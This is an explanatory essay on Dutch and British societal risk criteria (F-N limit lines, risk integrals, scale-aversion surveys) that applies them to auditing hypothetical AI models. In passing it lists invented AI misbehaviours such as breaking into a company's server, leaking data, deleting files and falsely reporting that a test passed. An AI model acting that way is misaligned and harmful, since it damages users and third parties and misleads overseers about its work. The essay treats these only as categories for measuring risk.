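*Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) is a history of the policy by someone who helped make it. LPG use grew quickly in the 1970s, partly because LPG was taxed less than petrol. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people. That year the Dutch environmental inspectorate issued interim rules for filling stations. They allowed no homes within 25 metres of the tank or filling point, at most 2 between 25 and 50 metres, 8 between 50 and 100 metres, and 15 between 100 and 150 metres. The rules already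 limited how many people one explosion could kill but contained nothing about its probability.

Dutch methods for calculating probabilities drew a good deal on British work. A British study of the industrial area at Canvey Island inspired a Dutch study of six installations near Rotterdam, which showed that analysts could estimate the risks of such installations, though at great expense. A national study of LPG followed in 1983. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, the LPG study calculated the expected number of deaths, the risk to a person at a given place, and the probability that a given number of people would die. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether the risks were acceptable.

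That question went to a government working committee on LPG. If safety decides the matter and doing nothing is an option, the government must always choose the option with the lowest risk, which may well be doing nothing, unless it declares some remaining risk acceptable. The committee's chairman, Gruijters, therefore asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. The answer was yes, provided that the government set general limits that did not depend on LPG. Ministers sent parliament limit values for individual and societal risk in February 1984.

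The square therefore came out of a political fight between the ministries responsible for the environment, transport and the economy over a particular fuel. The government explained its thinking more fully in *Premises for Risk Management*, a policy document from the end of the 1980s that extended the approach to other hazards. According to Ale, the government wanted to reflect the observation that the public gives much more weight to the size of a major accident than to its probability. This is a reason for an exponent above 1, but not for 2 in particular. Farmer's 1.5 would have reflected the same observation with a much smaller penalty for the largest accidents.

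The government also knew little about the risks of most activities outside the chemical industry, so it could not tell what the limits would cost. It announced the policy anyway and postponed binding rules until it knew more.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) notes that the government later applied the LPG line to every site covered by the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents. The same limit thus applied to a filling station and to a large chemical works, although a works with dozens of installations has many more ways to cause an accident. According to a report for the Dutch environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM), two official advisory councils objected to this and found the criterion hard for administrators to use.

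Jongejan objects that societal risk limits should ideally differ between hazards when the cost of reducing risk differs greatly. Fairness is a good reason to set the same limit on individual risk for everyone. But a limit on societal risk mainly determines how much safety society buys, and it makes sense to buy more where safety is cheap.

### What the Dutch line requires of an authority

From 2004, the Dutch External Safety Decree made the limit on individual risk binding, while the line for societal risk was only a guide value. An authority had to refuse any permit that would put homes, schools or hospitals where a person's yearly risk of death from the site exceeded 1 in a million. It could approve a site above the societal risk line if it justified the decision, and TU Delft points out that it also had to justify accepting a risk below the line.

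Lack of money kept the government from fully enforcing even the firmer limits. When the LPG limits were introduced, about 800 filling stations failed them. The government had enough money to deal with only 204, and Ale reports that it put off the rest. Officials drew up a full list of such unresolved cases only after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000.

The Environment and Planning Act replaced this system in January 2024. Its rules centre on "attention areas", the zones around a site where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people indoors unless they have extra protection. Municipalities must take societal risk into account when they allow buildings in these areas. They may still compare an F-N curve with the guide value, but national rules no longer require it. An auditor who cites the Dutch line today is using a well-known reference point that has a smaller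 legal role than before.

### Applying the line to an airport and to floods

The Dutch have argued for years about whether to apply the line to hazards it wasn't made for. The best-known case is Schiphol, the country's main airport. The danger to people on the ground was clear after 1992, when a cargo plane that had taken off from Schiphol crashed into flats in the Bijlmer district of Amsterdam.

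According to Schaerlaekens, Vrijling and colleagues assumed in a 2005 review of Dutch policy that the line for chemical installations also applied to Schiphol airport, and concluded that the airport exceeded it. The government had decided that the line did not apply to Schiphol. Vrijling and colleagues treated this decision as a new policy, and were surprised that the airport's economic importance should change how much risk was tolerable.

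Schaerlaekens considers that surprise mistaken. People accept a risk as part of a choice between alternatives, and a national airport has quite different alternatives from a chemical tank beside a housing estate. Larger activities also usually bring larger benefits. Planners can often avoid the tank's risk at little cost by building the homes elsewhere, so a strict limit is reasonable there even though the risk is small compared with others that people accept.

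This is a good argument against transferring a limit automatically, but almost any operator can use it by claiming that its activity is unusually valuable. If the government exempts an airport from one limit, it should say what level of risk would be too high for an airport. Otherwise, the exemption would permit any level of risk. AI developers could make the same claim about a popular model, and an auditor would also need to say what level of risk would be too high for that model.

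Flood policy is a clearer example of the Netherlands weighing deaths in two ways. Jongejan observed that the limit line for chemical sites penalised large accidents more than in proportion to the number of deaths, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences weighted every death equally. A flood is the hazard most likely to kill thousands of Dutch people at once, so a consistent aversion to large accidents should have affected flood policy first.

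When the Dutch government revised its flood standards, it commissioned research on whether to adopt the risk criteria used in industrial safety. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* reports risk estimates for the whole country. For each dike ring, an area that dikes and high ground protect from flooding, the researchers combined the chance of a flood with the expected number of deaths. They estimated deaths by multiplying the number of people in the flooded part by the share who would not escape in time and by a death rate of 0.5% to 1%. Societal risk was relatively high in the south-west, where both rivers and the sea threaten densely populated land. The possibility of several rings flooding in one event also significantly affected the national figure. Similarly, a shared trigger can turn many small AI failures into a large one.

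The Dutch standards that took effect in 2017 set a tolerable probability of failure for each main flood defence. A TU Delft textbook describes an approach behind them that sets limits based on individual risk, societal risk and economic cost, then applies the strictest of the three. In its worked example, the limit on individual risk allows a dike ring to flood once in 10,000 years. The textbook derives the societal limit, F = 0.11/N², from a national rule on the average and spread of yearly deaths.

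That line is 110 times as lenient as the one for chemical sites, but it would still be very demanding for a populous area. A dike ring whose floods killed 1,000 people could flood only once in about 9 million years, a failure rate few engineers could demonstrate. If the same ring flooded once in 10,000 years, it would meet the limit on individual risk but exceed the societal limit by a factor of about 900.

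### How the British criterion arose from Canvey Island

Canvey Island lies on the Thames east of London and had a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations close to homes. In the late 1970s HSE began publishing estimates of the risk to the surrounding population. Parliament discussed the reports, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the resulting limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

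HSE turned this decision into a general criterion in paragraph 136 of *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Under that criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, particularly where society has some choice about accepting the hazard. A "tolerable" risk is one that society is willing to live with for the sake of its benefits, provided that someone is controlling it properly, even if the risk is not acceptable to everyone.

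An older HSE table of major hazards, on the website of the nuclear regulator ONR, also puts the chance of a major event at Canvey at 1 in 5,000 a year, but that event would cause at least 1,500 deaths or serious injuries. This figure is not directly comparable with the figure of 50 deaths, because it includes injuries and covers a whole industrial complex. Paragraphs 134 to 136 of the 2001 document give no calculation that leads from one figure to the other, so the limit rests on someone's judgement of how much stricter a general limit for one activity should be than the risk that ministers had tolerated at Canvey.

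The frequency was also uncertain. HSE described the Canvey figures as a complex set of expert judgements, and warned that some estimates in the table might be up to ten times too high. Any such error carries over into a limit based on the risk that ministers accepted. If the true chance at Canvey was 1 in 50,000, ministers accepted a risk ten times smaller than they thought, and a limit based on the estimate would allow ten times the risk that people had really been living with.

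HSE said the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also said that some of its criteria were under review and that F-N curves have drawbacks, but found the curves helpful "in the absence of much else". It acknowledged that adding up different risks may require weights that nobody agrees on, for example for the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, or for the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. HSE still presents the document as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks, on a web page updated in July 2024.

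### Comparing the two lines

HSE's criterion is a single point, so drawing a line through it also requires a slope. The document refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths. A common choice is a slope of -1 on the logarithmic plot, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The constant C is then 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and the British line is F = 0.01/N.

The hypothetical chemical plant, whose worst accident is a toxic gas cloud, shows how far apart the lines are. The table gives frequencies per million years for accidents with at least the stated number of deaths.

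| Deaths | The plant | Dutch line | British line with a slope of -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 235 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 40 or more | 35 | 0.625 | 250 |
| 200 or more | 5 | 0.025 | 50 |

The plant's frequency is about 24 times the Dutch limit at 10 deaths and 200 times the limit at 200 deaths, but it stays below the British line throughout. The British line allows 100 times the Dutch frequency at 10 deaths and 1,000 times at 100 deaths. This gap comes from both the anchors and the slopes. With the Dutch exponent of 2, the British line would allow 500 times the Dutch frequency at every number of deaths.

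The two lines are applied differently, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Britain tolerates hundreds of times as much danger. HSE would normally rule out an activity above the British line unless its operator reduced the risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an operator below the line must still pass the ALARP test. The Dutch line was a guide value, which an authority could exceed if it gave reasons. The hypothetical plant might therefore get a permit in the Netherlands after a difficult public justification, while its British counterpart might have to spend heavily on safety despite being below the British line.

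The two countries also used their criteria for different decisions. According to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Netherlands applied its criteria for individual and societal risk to both existing and new situations, while Britain judged new buildings near existing plants by individual risk. HSE advises against most new housing where the yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it looks more closely and also considers the number of people. HSE treats planning separately because refusing permission for unbuilt homes costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

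British officials tried to give societal risk a larger role. UKOPA's *Societal risk seminar* (2009), a notice from the association of British pipeline operators, reports that HSE made initial estimates of societal risk for all major hazard sites between 2001 and 2004. About 55 sites seemed likely to need revised policies on nearby development and on-site safety. After the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, the official inquiry also asked for planning decisions to take societal risk into account, and its *Recommendations on land use* include an annex on the Dutch system.

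The definition of a single activity can matter as much as the numbers in the limit. HSE treats a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods as one activity, while the Dutch criterion for transport, as Jongejan reports it, is F = 0.01 divided by N² for each kilometre. If every kilometre of a 100-kilometre railway is exactly at the Dutch limit, accidents with 100 or more deaths could happen once in 10,000 years on the whole railway, which is also the British limit. For accidents with 10 or more deaths, the British limit is ten times stricter, although it would be the more lenient of the two if the Dutch criterion also applied to the whole railway.

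Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two systems and warned that the same number can mean different things in each because their legal and historical settings differ widely. Ale was still surprised that the results, in land use and levels of risk, were very similar. A plausible explanation is that the duty to keep improving pushes British risks well below the limit, while the option of justifying exceptions lets some Dutch risks stay above the guide value. If so, an auditor who copied only the line from either country would leave out rules that do much to determine the actual level of risk.

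### Why AI has no anchor yet

Both anchors come from political decisions about particular hazards. At Canvey Island, officials estimated the risk, published the estimate and had operators reduce the risk before ministers accepted what remained. In the Netherlands, the government set limits for a fuel that the country wanted to use, but could not afford to enforce them at most of the stations that failed to meet them. Neither process established how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. No legislature has yet examined an estimated curve of frequency and severity for an AI model and decided that the risk is just tolerable.

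Copying the industrial numbers doesn't fill this gap. The invented AI model with five kinds of misbehaviour causes 10,213 events a year of at least 1 unit of harm, nearly all of them false answers on minor points. If an auditor counted each unit of harm as one death, the Dutch line would allow one such event every 1,000 years, and the model would exceed that limit by a factor of about 10 million. This is absurd, because a minor false answer is far less serious than a death. If the auditor instead counted each unit as a millionth of a death, the model's worst event, a break-in of 10,000 units, would count as a hundredth of a death. The whole curve would then lie to the left of where either line begins, so neither line could be used to judge the model.

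Schaerlaekens gives several reasons to distrust revealed preference, or bootstrapping, which infers what risk is tolerable from what people have tolerated before. An auditor using this method might accept a new AI model because it has the same curve as last year's. The method is biased towards the status quo, since it assumes that whatever people accepted before is right for the future, and it ignores the alternatives and benefits that made them accept it. It is harder still to apply to AI, because people can hardly have accepted a risk that nobody had estimated for them, and developers have sometimes found severe misconduct by a model only after release. Canvey is a better precedent because the public debate came after the estimate.

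A limit line can still be useful for comparisons without an anchor. Researchers studying Dutch floods moved a line of fixed slope up the plot until it just touched a dike ring's curve, then recorded the line's constant C. They could then rank the rings by C without deciding which were acceptable. An auditor can do the same with successive versions of a model. With an exponent of 1, C is the largest product of frequency and harm at any point on the curve. For the invented model, C is 10,213, which comes from the false answers; the break-in gives 10,000. The ranking still depends on the slope the auditor chooses, and it doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough.

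If an auditor does need a threshold, the Dutch duty to give reasons both above and below the line is a better model than a simple pass mark. Suppose an auditor provisionally allows one event of 10,000 units or more every ten years. The invented model is expected to cause one a year, so its developer would have to explain why a release is justified at ten times the allowed rate. A developer whose estimate was below the threshold would have to show that the estimate is reliable, which would be difficult with only 10,000 clean test runs as evidence. The auditor should also publish the anchor, slope and cut-offs, and state whether the limit applies to one customer, one model or everything the developer runs. Otherwise a developer could meet the limit by dividing the same work among several models, just as a railway can meet a per-kilometre limit however long the line is.

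## Working out how much extra weight a limit line gives to large harms

A limit line steeper than -1 gives large accidents extra weight, and an auditor can calculate how much. The Dutch line allows accidents with 100 or more deaths one hundredth as often as accidents with 10 or more. If one site's accidents always kill 10 people and another's always kill 100, the first site may have 100 accidents for every one at the second. The line therefore treats 1,000 deaths across 100 small accidents as equal to 100 deaths in one large accident, so each death in the large accident counts ten times as much.

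### From the slope to a weight

The same reasoning works for any line of the form F = C/N^α. Such a line allows C events of size 1 a year but only C/N^α events of size N, so one event of size N counts as N^α events of size 1. The larger event does only N times as much harm as an event of size 1, so each unit of its harm gets a weight of N^α/N, or N^(α − 1).

With an exponent of 1, the weight is 1 at every size, and TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. With an exponent of 2, the weight equals N. Model B's severe failure does 10,000 units of harm, so the Dutch exponent of 2 gives each unit a weight of 10,000, while Farmer's exponent of 1.5 would give each a weight of 100.

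The constant C cancels out of this calculation, so moving a line up or down changes which models pass but not how much more weight the line gives a large event than a small one. The choice of unit also cancels when an auditor compares two models, because only the ratio between the sizes of their events matters. But an error in that ratio affects the comparison. If B's failure does twice as much harm as the auditor supposed, B's score doubles with an exponent of 1 and quadruples with an exponent of 2.

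Cut-offs also imply weights. The Dutch pipeline rule gives zero weight to accidents with fewer than 10 deaths, and the Flemish maximum in effect gives infinite weight to accidents above it.

Converting a weight into money is a good way to check whether anyone would defend it. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Høj did this using a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. With an exponent of 3, it counts as 7,000 trillion, at least 70 times the world's annual economic output. An auditor can do the same for Model B. If a unit of harm is worth €100, one severe failure does €1 million of damage but counts as €10 billion under the Dutch square.

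### The mean plus three standard deviations

The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences based its extra weight on how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. Its criterion for a whole country, as TU Delft gives it, is

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is the standard deviation. The number k sets the degree of risk aversion, and the proposed value is 3.

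The policy factor β loosens the limit for risks that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 10 for riding a motorcycle, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a factory or LPG station. For flooding, the left-hand side may therefore not exceed 10 deaths a year. The committee inferred these factors from accident statistics, assuming that the statistics show what society accepts. An AI model would be hard to place on this scale because its users choose it and benefit from it, as drivers do with cars, but a company whose server it breaks into did not choose the risk, much like someone living near a factory.

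If a hazard has a yearly chance p of killing N people, the standard deviation of the yearly deaths is N√(p(1 − p)). One of TU Delft's two systems has a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing a hundred. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.0. The textbook gives 0.0099 for the first, but that is the variance. With k = 3, the systems score 0.31 and 3.01.

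Models A and B can fail more than once a year. If the failures are independent and happen at random times, the standard deviation of yearly harm is h√f, where h is the harm per event and f is the number of events a year. For Model A this is 1 × √10,000, or 100 units, so its score is 10,000 + 3 × 100 = 10,300. For Model B it is 10,000 × √1, or 10,000 units, so its score is 10,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 40,000, about 3.9 times Model A's.

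This weight depends on how often the event happens. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives h√f/(hf) = 1/√f, which doesn't depend on the size of the event. Suppose both models carry out 10 billion tasks a year instead of 10 million. Model B then fails 1,000 times a year, so its total harm varies little from year to year relative to the mean, and it scores only 9% worse than Model A. Under the Dutch square it would still score 10,000 times worse. An auditor who adopts the rule based on standard deviations therefore treats severe failures more leniently, per unit of harm, as a product is used more. That would be a mistake if the failures had a common trigger, because the total could then vary widely from year to year.

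The rule also offers a rationale for the exponent of 2, which the dispute over LPG did not. Suppose a country has n sites, each with a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. If the accidents are independent, their variances add up, and the national standard deviation is about N√(np). For rare, large accidents the mean is small enough to ignore. Setting k × N√(np) equal to β × 100 and solving for p gives

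p = (β × 100 / (k√n))² / N²

This is a limit line with an exponent of 2, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of deaths but only with the square root of the probability.

With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, the constant is 0.001, the same as in the Dutch line for hazardous installations. But the committee's scale gives a factory a β of 0.01, which would make the line nine times as strict. The derivation shows that the Dutch line is compatible with a limit on national variation, but officials had set the line for other reasons.

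Rules that penalise variation also respond to uncertainty about how many people a given accident would kill. Jonkman (2007), in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, found that this uncertainty leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged but alters the standard deviation, so it can determine whether a hazard complies with a quadratic limit line. The effect depends largely on whether the deaths are linked. Suppose a toxic cloud reaches 1,000 people, each with a 10% chance of dying. If the deaths are independent, about 100 people die, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If all 1,000 share one badly sealed building, there may be a 10% chance that everyone dies and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still 100, but the average of its square is about ten times as large. A thousand companies that run the same AI agent with the same settings are like the people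 in that building, so an auditor who squares harms needs to know how similar the companies' systems are.

### Risk integrals

HSE also used a weight between these extremes, which it applied through a risk integral. This multiplies the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths raised to a power, and adds up the results. With a power of 1, it is the potential loss of life. Carter and Hirst (2000) considered one of the weighted indicators that HSE used to advise local planning authorities in *'Worst case' methodology for the initial assessment of societal risk*.

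HSE's withdrawn guidance on ALARP decisions gives boundary values for the risk integral, and an exponent of 1.4 approximately reproduces them. The guidance puts the upper boundary of the tolerable region at a potential loss of life of 75,000 and a risk integral of about 500,000. If a site's curve follows the British line, F = 0.01/N per year, up to 1,000 deaths, and frequencies are expressed per million years, the potential loss of life is 74,900 and the integral with an exponent of 1.4 is about 520,000. The same exponent fits the lower boundary, where HSE gives a potential loss of life of 520 and a risk integral of 2,000, if the line there is 100 times lower and stops at 100 deaths.

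With this exponent, Model B's failure counts as 10,000^1.4 (about 398,000) small errors, and each unit of its harm has a weight of about 40. But the guidance told inspectors to base their judgements on the potential loss of life, because recent research had cast doubt on the use of explicit scale aversion.

Calculating an integral properly requires the whole curve, so HSE developed a rough version called ARICOMAH. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) describes this method, in which the analyst enters only the frequency of the worst accident and the number of people it would harm. The method fills in the smaller accidents with a line of slope -1. For large toxic releases that the wind carries in one direction, it consistently overestimated the frequency of the worst case, which HSE could accept in a tool for deciding which sites to examine first.

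Fowler and colleagues then proposed a more accurate method for toxic gases. At a typical chlorine site, 5 accident scenarios reproduced the high-casualty end of a curve that normally required 51. The method was less useful for a site with flammable materials, where the worst accidents were smaller and the analyst could not leave out many scenarios.

These shortcuts suit an analyst who knows the worst case, for example from the size of the largest tank. An AI auditor usually knows most about frequent errors and least about the worst case. The assumed slope can also be badly wrong. If an auditor knew only that Model B's worst failure does 10,000 units of harm once a year and applied the ARICOMAH assumption, they would add thousands of smaller failures that B doesn't have and estimate its expected harm at about 98,000 units instead of 10,000.

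### How much worse each rule makes Model B

The table applies each rule to the two models. For the limit lines and the risk integral, a model's score is the number of events a year times the harm per event raised to the exponent. The last column gives the failure rate at which Model B would score the same as Model A.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | B's score divided by A's | B would match A if it failed |
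|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | once a year |
| Limit line with a slope of -1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | once a year |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 10,300 | 40,000 | 3.9 | once in 10 years |
| Risk integral, exponent 1.4 | 10,000 | 398,000 | 40 | once in 40 years |
| Farmer's exponent, 1.5 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | once in 100 years |
| Dutch line, exponent 2 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | once in 10,000 years |

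The rules with a ratio above 1 all express what Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call catastrophe aversion, which is a preference for less spread-out losses when the average is the same. The strength of that preference varies enormously between the rules. The ratios of 3.9 and 10,000 both come from Dutch practice, so an auditor who says only that a verdict "follows the Dutch approach" tells readers almost nothing about the weight. The larger ratio follows from a limit line that can be derived from the rule that gives the smaller one. The standard deviations of the two models differ by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000, and adding the same mean of 10,000 to both reduces the ratio to 3.9.

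A higher exponent also makes the verdict depend more on the weakest data. In the invented model with five kinds of misbehaviour, the break-in accounts for 38% of expected harm, but for 86% of the weighted total with an exponent of 1.4 and 98% with the Dutch exponent of 2. The break-in rate is also very uncertain, because 10,000 clean test runs could not rule out a rate thousands of times higher than the one in the table. With the Dutch exponent, the misbehaviour that the auditor had measured well would make up at most about 2% of the score.

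### Why a limit line sees only one point

A limit line and a weighted sum with the same exponent give the same result for a hazard whose accidents are all the same size, but they can give different results for any other hazard. For this reason, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are unreasonable and inconsistent.

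Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument using a hazard's intolerability, v. This is the largest ratio, across all sizes n, of the frequency on the hazard's curve to the frequency on the limit line. A curve with v = 1 just touches the line, and one with v = 2 exceeds it by a factor of two at its worst point. A regulator choosing between hazards would pick the one with the smallest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it minimises a maximum. The rest of the curve could rise or fall a good deal without affecting v.

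Høj gives an example with an odd result, in which two hazards just pass the limit line F = 0.01/N although one kills 7.5 times as many people as the other. The first hazard's accidents all kill the same number of people. It causes 0.01 deaths a year whether it kills 10 people once in 1,000 years or 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. The second hazard has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line over that whole range. The expected number of deaths is the area under the curve, so this hazard causes 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths a year.

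HSE's boundary of 75,000 deaths per million years is the same 0.075 a year, so HSE set it at the level of a site that follows the line throughout. The two tests can therefore give very different results for a site with only one kind of accident. Suppose that accident would kill 1,000 people and happens once in 15,000 years. The site's potential loss of life is 0.067 a year, which is below the boundary, but the accident is almost seven times as frequent as the line allows.

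A limit line can also miss most of a reduction in expected harm from the invented AI model. On a line with an exponent of 1, the model's worst point is at 1 unit of harm, where there are 10,213 events a year. If the developer eliminated the data leaks, the file deletions and the false reports of passing a test, expected harm would fall by 23%, from 26,000 to 20,000 units, but the worst point would fall by only about 2%, to 10,001. A developer judged by the line alone would therefore have little reason to fix any of the three.

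### Why the verdicts don't add up

Evans and Verlander regarded the inconsistency as the more serious fault. If two hazards are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable when judged against their combined allowance. Evans and Høj use a counterexample to show that limit lines can fail this requirement. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people once in 100 years. On the line F = 1/N, each has v = 1 and is therefore just tolerable.

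For the combined system, the allowances add up to 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, against an allowance of 0.2, so v is 0.55 at that point. At 100 deaths, v is 0.5. The combined system appears to have almost half its allowance unused, although neither system has become safer. This is because each hazard was at its limit at a different size, where the other hazard's allowance was mostly unused.

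The result is more extreme for models A and B, which are both exactly at the limit on a line that allows 10,000/N events a year. If a developer combined them in one product with both allowances, v would be about 0.5. Both models could then fail 1.9 times as often and the combined product would still pass, even though each model would be over its own limit.

As a remedy, Evans and Verlander proposed minimising expected disutility. The analyst gives each size of event a disutility, a number for how bad it is, multiplies that by the event's frequency and adds up the results. If disutility equals the number of deaths, each system in Evans and Høj's example scores 1 and the combination scores 2, which equals its allowance. The scores add up this way whatever disutility the analyst chooses. Raising the number of deaths to the power 1.4, for example, would give a risk integral, which is just as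 consistent. The objection is therefore to using a line as a test, so an auditor can accept it and still give large harms extra weight.

Choosing a sum forces the auditor to let one harm compensate for another. A model that made far fewer small errors could be allowed a more frequent severe failure if the total stayed the same. Someone who rejects this might prefer a limit line, which sets a separate ceiling for each size of harm. But the counterexample shows that the result can then change when somebody groups the same hazards differently. This problem is less serious where the line only triggers closer scrutiny, like the Dutch guide value, than where it decides the outcome.

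Not all later authors have accepted expected disutility as the right framework. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) returns to Farmer's approach and develops a form of risk aversion that goes beyond expected utility theory, the standard theory behind the proposal. It is meant for hazards such as nuclear accidents, which engineers can make less likely but not less severe. Høj repeats the original objection and adds that a steep slope is a poor substitute for estimating the indirect consequences of a large accident and including them in the harm.

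### Splitting a hazard until every part passes

The grouping problem also works in the opposite direction when each part of a hazard gets a full allowance. Suppose a Dutch chemical site could have an accident with 100 deaths once in 5 million years, twice the frequency that the line allows. If the site becomes two facilities with half the risk each, both are exactly at the limit, although the neighbours face the same danger as before. The Dutch criterion is vulnerable to this because authorities apply it to each facility separately.

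An auditor can make the same mistake by giving every category of misbehaviour its own limit. If the limit is 10,000 divided by N events a year, the invented model's five behaviours all pass when tested one at a time. The false answers and the break-in are exactly at the limit, and the other three are at a fifth of it. But adding up the expected harms shows that the model does 26,000 units of harm a year, 2.6 times as much as Model A or Model B, which are also exactly at the limit. Putting the behaviours on one cumulative curve barely helps in this case, because the curve exceeds the line by only 2%.

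A developer could also divide a hazard among several products or versions. Under the provisional limit of one event of 10,000 units every ten years, it could sell Model B as ten products, each doing a tenth of the tasks. Each product would pass because it would have a severe failure only once in ten years, but the developer's customers and their neighbours would still suffer one a year. Releasing a new version every month has a similar effect if the auditor counts failures over the lifetime of a version. Each version would cause a twelfth of a failure on average before it was replaced, and might not be in use long enough to look dangerous.

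The Dutch derivation contains a partial remedy. Its formula for p has the number of sites, n, in the denominator, so doubling the number of sites halves the frequency allowed at each. If Model B were split into ten identical versions, the auditor would allow each version one severe failure in a hundred years, and all ten would fail the test, as the undivided model does. This works because the versions are alike. Dividing the line between parts as different as models A and B brings back the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander identified.

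A sum avoids that difficulty, since the auditor can divide a total of, say, 20,000 units in any proportion. But the auditor must divide it, because ten products that are each allowed 20,000 units of harm can cause 200,000 between them, whatever rule the auditor uses to score each one. It is safer to set the limit for everything the developer runs over a fixed period, such as a year, and to use the scores of separate behaviours and versions only to find where the harm comes from.

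## Deciding whether large harms deserve extra weight

Depending on the rule, Model B is anywhere from equally as bad as Model A to 10,000 times as bad, and arithmetic can't show which rule is right. Dutch ministers justified their steep limit line by citing the public's concern about large accidents. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether people want large accidents to count for more than their share of deaths, and most of the studies have found that they don't.

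### What surveys found about scale aversion

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) drew on several empirical studies and argued that the evidence did not justify any formula for social cost based only on the number of deaths. This included the powers of N used in risk integrals.

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend on safety. In the main survey, in 1994, researchers asked 222 passengers whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% agreed and 67% disagreed (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*).

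Respondents then chose between two schemes that cost the same and would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Of these respondents, 46% preferred the scheme that prevented small accidents, 23% preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and the rest found them equally good. Some doubted that money could do much about large accidents, whose causes are unusual and hard to predict, so their answers may partly reflect how well they thought each scheme would work rather than how much they valued preventing each kind of accident. People did value safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads, but *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) attributes this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a catastrophe.

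Surveys about main-line railways gave similar results. In 1998, 20% of a sample of 130 thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. A crash at Ladbroke Grove in London then killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage, yet the figure in a follow-up survey of 150 people was only 23%. Two larger surveys in 2006, with 1,033 people interviewed at home and 1,957 online, compared programmes that would each prevent ten deaths. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing one in an accident with a single victim, but this was not significantly higher (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010, *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*). Even at face value, a ratio of 1.18 for an accident that kills ten people corresponds to an aversion exponent of only about 1.07.

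The researchers' averaging method is open to dispute. They gave each respondent's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then calculated an index by dividing the average score for large accidents by the average for small ones. Suppose one person values preventing a death in a large accident ten times as highly as in a small one, and another values both equally. The ordinary average of their ratios is 5.5, but the index is (1 + 1)/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, argued that the index is biased against people who want more spent on large accidents, according to *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014), an article on the news site Phys.org.

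Thomas preferred the ordinary average, which is also flawed. If one person values large accidents twice as highly and another values small ones twice as highly, the average ratio is 1.25 in favour of whichever type the researcher puts in the numerator. For the Underground survey, the index gives a ratio of 0.79 and the ordinary average gives 0.98, so neither shows a premium for large accidents. The 2006 ratio of 1.18 depends on the index and might be higher with an ordinary average.

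Jones-Lee worked on most of these British surveys, so it matters that other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities*, studied 87 people in Sweden who knew about risk and crisis management from their work or education. They used a series of trade-offs to infer how bad each person considered death tolls between 0 and 1,000. Most respondents were risk seeking, meaning they would rather gamble between no deaths and a larger toll than accept a smaller toll for certain. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving accidents with 1 to 100 possible deaths, and found risk aversion in neither group.

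The main evidence on the other side comes from Momal's survey of staff at IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety. Momal asked them what number the probability of a nuclear accident must be divided by to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Someone who answers that halving the risk requires dividing the probability by four has, in effect, an aversion exponent of 2. About 30% of the 37 respondents gave neutral answers throughout. The others' answers for an accident on the scale of Fukushima implied exponents above 2.5 on average.

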